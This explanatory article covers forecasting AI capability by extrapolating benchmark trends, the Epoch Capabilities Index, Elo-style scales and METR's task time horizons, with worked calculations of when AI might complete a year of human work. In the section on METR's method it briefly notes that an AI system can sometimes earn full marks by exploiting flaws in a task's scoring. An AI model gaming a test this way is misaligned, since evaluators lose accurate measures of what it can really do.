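# Extrapolating AI capability far beyond observed performance

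## What is extrapolated when AI ability is forecast?

Extrapolation means estimating a value outside the range of the data. A doctor who knows a child's height at ages four, five and seven can estimate the height at six with some confidence, which is interpolation. Estimating the height at thirty is extrapolation, and a straight line through the same measurements would give an adult height of about two and a half metres. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) far above its present level are necessarily extrapolations, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. Forecasters fit a curve to something they can measure on existing systems and read off a later point.

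*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats trend extrapolation as one of several forecasting methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that start from available computing power. The review values extrapolation for being based on observations but criticises it for assuming a trend without breaks. Its other criticism applies even before a trend is extrapolated, because nobody knows quite how the things researchers can measure relate to the general intelligence they want to forecast.

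### Ability and its effects

AI researchers infer a model's ability from its answers to test questions, much as a teacher infers a pupil's mathematical ability from an exam. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the psychologists' term "construct" for the hidden quantity and objects that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. A score can misrepresent capability when test questions leak into the training data, the answer key contains mistakes, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifts the score.

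A forecaster of AI ability extrapolates one of its visible effects, such as the questions a system answers, the tasks it finishes, the ratings people give its replies, its falling error in predicting text, or faster research at a company that uses AI. The forecaster assumes that ability changes with that effect, and this assumption is easy to forget. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that readers of the best-known plot of task lengths may take it to show "AI software development capabilities". The plot is based on a statistical estimate of something narrower, the time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a system can complete half the time in one particular collection.

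A speedup in research is harder to interpret than any test score. The evaluation organisation METR tried to judge how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found more than one plausible interpretation for much of it.

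A forecast can depend on which effect is measured. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, three of its four measures showed an acceleration. For the fourth, an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, a single straight line was the best fit. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that the index showed no acceleration because recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. That explanation may be right, but a forecaster who had used only this index would have extended a different trend.

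Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the dependence out as an equation. In slightly simplified notation:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score and θ the ability. The function h stands for a particular version of a particular benchmark, p for the prompts and tools around the model, r for the computing budget during the test, j for the judge or scoring procedure, and ε for random error. Costa does not estimate the equation and uses it only to keep track of these factors. It shows that Y can rise while θ stays the same if testers give a model better tools or a larger budget.

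### Training, saturation and the shapes of curves

Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each next word. The training loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If *q* is always one quarter, the loss is 1.39; if *q* rises to one half, the loss falls to 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity, and for forecasting they measure it on text that they kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, claims that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

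Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation in two attempts out of eight. After many rounds of reward for correct solutions, it might solve it in six out of eight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still finds loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

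A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores then level off whether or not ability is still improving. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits on which researchers once tried out new techniques. Current methods get about 99.87% right, or 13 errors in 10,000 images. A better method could correct at most those 13, and some of them may be illegible or mislabelled.

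Much of what follows depends on whether curves are drawn on an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Kearns plots the computation used to train language models, which has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 100,000 in six years. This growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while on an ordinary axis the first half of the period would be too close to zero to see.

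A quantity that grows by the same factor in each period grows exponentially and has a constant doubling time. A logistic, or S-shaped, curve starts nearly the same way and then levels off towards a ceiling. Its formula is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of L. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same start and a ceiling of 100.

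| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

With measurement errors of even one point, nobody could tell these apart in year 3, but by year 10 they differ by a factor of eleven. A percentage score has to level off because it cannot pass 100. That limit comes from the scoring rule, so ability may not level off with the score.

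### What "observed" means in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI fits to models' results on many benchmarks. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Stronger models have followed, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so their data extends further than everyone else's. Anthropic's published charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

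### Three steps that forecasters run together

The forecast "By 2032 AI will outperform the best biologists" extrapolates beyond the period the data cover, the human range of ability, and the conditions of any test. Any one of these extrapolations can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Extrapolating beyond the data is the ordinary statistical problem, and it involves no comparison with humans. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models whose loss OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in the trend in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the older slope for two years gives a further drop of 0.04, while extending the newer one gives a drop of 0.31.

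People compare AI performance with the human range, the spread from a typical practitioner to the best person in a field. Saying that AI exceeds human performance need not involve extrapolation. Models already score above the average human on many benchmarks, which is what "superhuman" commonly means in that literature, as Kearns notes. And a forecast about a task that machines still do badly can extend a decade past the data without reaching the human level. The comparison is less useful when a benchmark has little room above expert performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test over many academic subjects, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and Sarma and colleagues put human experts at roughly 90%. Only about ten points remain above expert level, so no continuation of the MMLU curve, however well fitted, could describe a system far beyond an expert.

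Forecasts also rely on inferences from test scores to ability outside the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three such inferences, each with its own conditions: from a score to new items of the same kind, from there to other benchmarks, and from those to the task in general. (They call the second inference "extrapolation", which is not how forecasters use the word.) Drawing on the theory of educational testing, they argue that a failure in any one inference can undermine the conclusion. Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers collected a fresh set of images by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their order stayed the same. The scoring rule also allowed five guesses per picture, so a model could get full marks by naming the right breed of dog along with four unrelated things. Freiesleben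 and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more securely than claims about how good any of them is. This is awkward for distant forecasts, since "far above human level" is a claim about how good a model is.

Even a system that can do the work outside a test may take a long time to affect society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed, and affecting society. They note that electric power raised productivity in American factories two to four decades after it was first adopted. They doubt that AI will be as slow, since software spreads through existing networks. A forecaster still has to say whether a date refers to the capability, its deployment, or its effects on society.

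### From inputs to milestones

Some forecasters simply plot an effect against the calendar. Others try to say what drives it, and their reasoning usually runs along a chain:

computation, data and algorithms → training loss → benchmark scores → latent score → milestone

A latent score, such as the ECI, is an ability estimate inferred from results on many tasks. A milestone is a statement in words, such as "outperforms the best researchers". Each arrow is a separate assumption, and evidence for one gives little support to the next.

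The link from inputs to loss has the best support, which comes from fitted formulas known as scaling laws. However, outsiders often do not know the inputs. 机器之心 reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer, and that people had tended to guess too high.

Loss does not determine a model's benchmark scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the recent pace of the ECI, that 22-point gap represents more than a year and a half of progress, and a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed it.

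Forecasters use a statistical model to derive a latent score from benchmark scores, and the result depends on that statistical model. Kearns finds that the usual methods, when applied to language models, tend to recover little more than the language model's size. A forecaster who relates such a score to computation is then partly relating size to itself.

The last step, deciding which latent score counts as "outperforms the best researchers", gets the least attention. The fitting procedure doesn't determine the score, so someone has to choose it. Wording alone can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

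Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four arrows an 80% chance of holding, and that they fail independently. The whole chain then has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of holding. These numbers are only illustrative, and a failed arrow could make the forecast too low as easily as too high. Plotting ability against time avoids the multiplication, but only by assuming that all the inputs keep growing as they have.

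Comparing each model's training computation with what the model can do would help, because it would check several links at once. Costa tried this with a public record of 62 systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a measured time horizon. All seven were closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. None dated from 2026, because the record had no computation estimate for any closed model released that year.

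## Can ability be measured on a scale with no top?

A percentage score cannot pass 100, so forecasting systems far beyond today's requires a scale with no maximum. Elo ratings and the ECI are two such scales. Both rate a player or model by how often it succeeds against opponents or on tests of varying difficulty.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a number and adjusts it after every game. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If *d* is one player's lead over another in rating points, that player's expected score in a game between them is

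expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player's expected score rises to 0.64 with a lead of 100 rating points, 0.91 with a lead of 400, and 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99, with a lead of 800. Players gain points when they score higher than the formula predicts and lose points when they score lower.

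Ratings can keep rising because they can be calculated through a chain of opponents. If A is 800 points above B, and B is 800 above C, then A is 1,600 above C and should score 99.99% against C. This can be calculated without playing the tens of thousands of games it would take to check. The method also works for chatbots. Two of them answer the same question, a person picks the better answer, and the winner gains points.

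A large lead in ratings means that one side wins reliably, but that side may not be much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines two workers, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can spot differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so her rating for winning jobs will be far above Bob's. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will find them hard to tell apart, so their ratings will be close, though neither worker has changed. Likewise, a forecast in Elo points gives the odds that a future system beats a present one, but not how much better its work would be.

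### Benchmarks in place of opponents

The ECI replaces the opponent with a benchmark. Its formula comes from item response theory, a method that educational researchers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who set out the method for AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the model's result on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as C passes D. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 1. When C equals D, the model should score 0.5. If every benchmark has the same slope, this is the Elo formula in other units.

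Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fitting procedure starts every C and D at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates or the amount of computation. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models connect them. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics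 problems, can't separate OpenAI's first GPT from GPT-2 because both would score zero, and WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, can't separate o1 from o3 because both would score close to full marks. Models and benchmarks between these extremes connect them on one scale.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the differences unchanged, and therefore all the predictions. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's current index (ECI) instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the older scale those two models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one older unit equals about 24 ECI points. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed both the data and the fitting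 method.

A single number is also a simplification, as Ho and colleagues admit. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, predicted scores account for an average of 81% of the variation in real scores. But Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, with differences as large as several months of progress. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where it was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two systems with an overall score of 200 could therefore have quite different strengths.

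### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues measured progress using only frontier models, meaning those that had the highest score when they came out. The frontier score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They then extended the line by three years, to October 2028. Three years at 0.55 add 1.65 units, which would take GPT-5's 2.65 to 4.30. The paper gives about 4.4, presumably because the fitted line does not pass exactly through GPT-5. Since a score of 4.4 means little by itself, they converted it into a time horizon, using models whose horizons METR had measured:

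time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours. The table applies it to five possible scores for 2028.

| Score C in 2028 | How to arrive at it | Hours | Calendar weeks (168 hours) | Working weeks (40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | GPT-5 plus three years at 0.45 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.30 | GPT-5 plus three years at 0.55 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.40 | the paper's stated forecast | 1,920 | 11 | 48 |
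| 4.50 | slightly above the stated forecast | 2,780 | 17 | 70 |
| 4.66 | GPT-5 plus three years at 0.67 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The paper forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. That horizon corresponds to a capability score of 4.5, but the paper's own score of 4.4 gives 11 weeks, and the simple sum of 4.30 gives 8. Each extra 0.1 in the score multiplies the horizon by about 1.45. The gap between 4.3 and 4.5 therefore more than doubles the horizon, though it represents less than five months of progress at the fitted rate.

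The figures match only if a week has 168 hours, whereas a time horizon counts hours of human work. Eleven such weeks equal nearly a year of full-time work, so a reader who pictures a two- or three-month office project will greatly underestimate the amount of work involved.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty in the yearly rate, but the conversion formula is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60% of the models with measured horizons and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. That is a good result, but the forecast applies the formula 1.75 units above GPT-5, which has the highest score in the paper. If the formula were right for GPT-5 but its slope were 5% steeper than 3.69, the horizon at a score of 4.4 would be 38% longer.

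So far the frontier has moved faster than this line. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points, or about one of the older units, above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. At 0.55 units a year, the gain over that time would have been about 0.7. Fable 5.2 is also above Epoch AI's more recent trend, which put the frontier at 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. As Bogaart and colleagues rightly note, this is a single data point.

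### Steady, faster or slower

In the forecast above, the same models' capability rises in a straight line while their time horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 every year. The formula also gives their score on any particular benchmark. The next table assumes that the ECI rises by 14 points a year. It uses ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty from above, and Epoch AI's estimate, made when the index came out, that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon.

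| Year | ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Time horizon, as a multiple of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 24% | 1 |
| 1 | 154 | 86% | 7 |
| 2 | 168 | 99% | 49 |

Progress is steady on the ECI. It slows sharply on ARC-AGI, from a gain of 62 percentage points in the first year to 13 in the second. It speeds up when measured in hours of work, with the second year adding seven times as much as the first. A claim that AI progress is accelerating can therefore be checked only if it includes a unit, such as hours or ECI points. Even the word "exponential" is ambiguous. When Epoch AI compared possible growth curves in April 2026, it fitted them to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the curve it labelled exponential would be a double exponential in minutes.

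The choice of scale also changes forecasts. A forecaster who had seen only years 0 and 1 would expect 13 times the year 0 hours in year 2 by extending a straight line through the hours, and 49 times by extending one through the ECI.

A sudden change in the rate of progress is harder to explain by the choice of unit. According to Epoch AI, models without reasoning gained only 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 since reasoning models arrived. A smooth change of unit multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so the second would still be more than twice the first. The break would disappear only if the scale itself had a kink at that point, which Lewis thinks it may.

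### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis's broader claim is that no available measure of AI capability has equal intervals. The Celsius scale has them, since going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 50 to 60. Claims about how fast something changes, or whether it is speeding up, need this kind of scale. Lewis argues that to build one for capability, the test result has to be almost exactly proportional to whatever the test measures, which in turn has to be almost exactly proportional to what people care about. A looser relationship is enough for a ranking. Faster footballers are better, other things being equal, but nobody would say that running 5% faster makes a player 5% better.

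In the ECI, the logistic function determines the size of a step. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different function would give different step sizes, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem because any sensible curve would show the same broad trend.

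The more serious objection is that researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models, so the measure changes along with the abilities being measured. The formula can account for this only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

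Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The scale may therefore have begun to favour these models just as they appeared, which would produce a break in the trend even if the pace of progress had not changed. METR's tasks could produce a similar break where a set of very short tasks gives way to a set of longer ones. If so, the two measures do not confirm each other. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration, correctly recorded, would leave the same pattern.

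Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, similarly advises using ordinary benchmarks to rank models and note milestones, but not extending their trend lines. Vaintrob worries less about time horizons, because hours exist outside the test, but Lewis does worry about them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the time horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

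Epoch AI partly agrees. It describes the ECI as linear in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Even the claim about impressiveness is doubtful. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by about twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many users had felt that the later improvement was the smaller one. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less striking, or that sparse data made the early models' scores unreliable.

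Several readers replied that forecasters can manage without equal intervals. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that even temperature once had this problem. Gas thermometers and thermometers based on electrical conductivity agree only at the two points where their makers set them to match. Engineers still look for measurements that predict the outcomes they need, and they keep checking that the predictions hold. A commenter on Vaintrob's essay asks for a counterexample to the idea that a line that has been straight so far will stay straight, even on a warped axis.

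For forecasting, this reply seems right. A scale can help predict what comes next even if its intervals are unequal. The ECI's predecessor predicted time horizons for models left out of the fit, accounting for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data to compare. But the reply doesn't support claims such as "twice as capable" or "halfway to superhuman", which also need equal intervals and a real zero. The reply also depends on continued checking, and nobody can check a prediction about scores that no model has reached.

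### The hardest benchmarks

To learn what a very high score would mean in practice, a forecaster has to look at the hardest benchmarks, whose positions on the scale are the least certain because models' scores on them fall on the flat end of the S-curve. Suppose the best models all score about 2% on a new benchmark. Then σ(α(C − D)) = 0.02, so α(C − D) is about −3.9. The benchmark's difficulty is about 19 ECI points above those models if it is as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 49 points above them if it is as shallow as WeirdML. At 14 points a year, models would reach 50% in 16 months in the first case and in three and a half years in the second. The 2% is also uncertain, because on a benchmark of 50 questions it amounts to one correct answer.

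Estimating how steep a benchmark's curve is requires models that do fairly well on it, and a new, very hard benchmark has few or none. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore places such benchmarks somewhat too high on the difficulty scale. Their estimates put FrontierMath's hardest tier and a few others well above every model of 2025, with wide error bars.

Estimates of ability are also less precise for models at the edge of the scale. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, o3 has a score of 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval about three points wide, since many benchmarks are neither too easy nor too hard for it. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023, has a score of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72. A system far above the existing tests would have the opposite problem, with nearly every score close to 100%. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues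 (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are already getting harder to measure. Epoch AI calculates an ECI only for models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a system that scored above 90% on everything would have no ECI until somebody wrote harder tests.

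## How far can the trend in task length be carried forward?

A time horizon is easier to grasp than an ECI score, because everyone knows what an hour of work is. METR's plot of time horizons against release dates is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so it is easy to extend the line to the date when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month or a year, but the longest tasks behind most of that line take a person about 30 hours.

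### From timed experts to a trend line

To measure how long a task is, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a program can score (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of speeding up a Python program that tests trading strategies, which takes a programmer about eight hours. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

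An AI system then attempts the same tasks, six times each, with tools and a limit on how much text it may produce. Reviewers look through suspicious runs, since a system can sometimes get full marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the chance that the system completes a task of that length. A higher α means a more able system, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. With these values, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 26-minute task and a 24% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

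Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If log₂ of the horizon rises by 1 every 131 days, the horizon doubles every 131 days. METR doesn't use release dates in any of the earlier steps, so the method doesn't force the points to fall on a line.

When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR's human times come from experts who are seeing each task for the first time, so they reflect how long someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, would take. Even at a system's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

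The 80% and 50% horizons are less independent than they look. Thomas Kwa explains in a note for METR (2026) that a curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks separately, so a system that improves on long tasks may get a lower 80% horizon. Suppose the system above completes a few more long tasks, and the best-fitting curve now has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a shallower slope of 0.45. Its 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to 21, even though it does short tasks as well as before.

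### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which tasks and years it includes. The table gives confidence intervals where METR calculated them.

| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 170 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| March 2025, 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
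| March 2025, 170 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, longer tasks added | newest trend | 3.6 months, or about 110 days | 10 times |

The second task set came with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only about half of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 comes from leaving out the years before 2023. The rest comes from the change of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, though METR had kept the old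 readings for the three earliest models.

Kinniment and colleagues updated the plot again on 20 November 2026. They added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is faster than the doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 but slower than the 89 days for models since 2024, so these figures alone don't show that growth sped up during 2026. Press reports of the update also give a doubling time of four months for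 the original plot, which is close to the January 2026 figure. The March 2025 figure was about seven months.

### The date of a work-year

To extend the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and the target and multiplies them by the doubling time:

time needed = log₂(target / present horizon) × doubling time

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working year of 50 weeks at 40 hours is 2,000 hours, which is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in early 2030 if it doubled every 196 days (4.0 years in total), in autumn 2028 if it doubled every 131 days (2.6 years), and in spring 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months (2.2 years).

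However, the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | 4.6 years | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |
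| 12 hours | 7.4 | 4.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |

The dates range from the summer of 2027 to the autumn of 2030. The interval alone spans 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the fastest rate and nearly two years at the slowest.

These dates are not equally plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of about five hours. If Opus 4.6 had reached 66 hours, the horizon would have doubled every 20 days between the two releases, unless the estimate for Opus 4.5 was also far too low. Both models took the same long tasks, so an error in those tasks could easily have affected both estimates in the same direction. A cautious forecaster would start from the fitted line, which averages over many models, rather than from the latest point.

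The November 2026 update provides a newer starting point, a horizon of 40 hours. A year of work, or 2,000 hours, is 5.6 doublings away. Counting from the date of the update, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in August 2028 at the fastest rate, November 2028 at the middle rate and December 2029 at the slowest. Each date is within about three months of the one calculated from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. A month of work, or 160 hours, is only two doublings away, and the forecasts for it run from June to December 2027. The choice of rate matters much less for the month than for the year, because an error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling.

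These dates all refer to a 50% success rate. If β is 0.6, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. That adds about eight months at the fastest rate and 15 months at the slowest. The dates also assume that the line stays straight, but Moss (2026) found in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that four differently shaped curves fit the version 1.1 data equally well and give very different forecasts.

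### Readings above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its plot, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos was the last model on the version 1.1 plot.

To measure a system's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of the second kind. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

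When a system completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond any of them, and small changes in the tasks or results move that point a long way. Suppose METR had ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and β were 0.6. A system that completed six of them would have a horizon of about 26 hours, and one that completed eight would have a horizon of 79 hours, three times as long. In an interview that Lee quotes, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

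The estimate had already dropped from 14.5 to 12 hours by the time Cotra wrote, apparently because METR had corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), says the correction changed estimates by up to 20% for recent models and less for earlier ones. Barry adds that the results become more sensitive to choices about how to fit the curve as the task set saturates.

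Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty in the estimates for a while. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the first task set and 2.3 times on the second. Three weeks after METR released the second set, it published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and the upper end of the interval was 5.5 times that estimate.

Long tasks are also hard to time. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to take part. At that rate, each attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 and take a year. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in that year.

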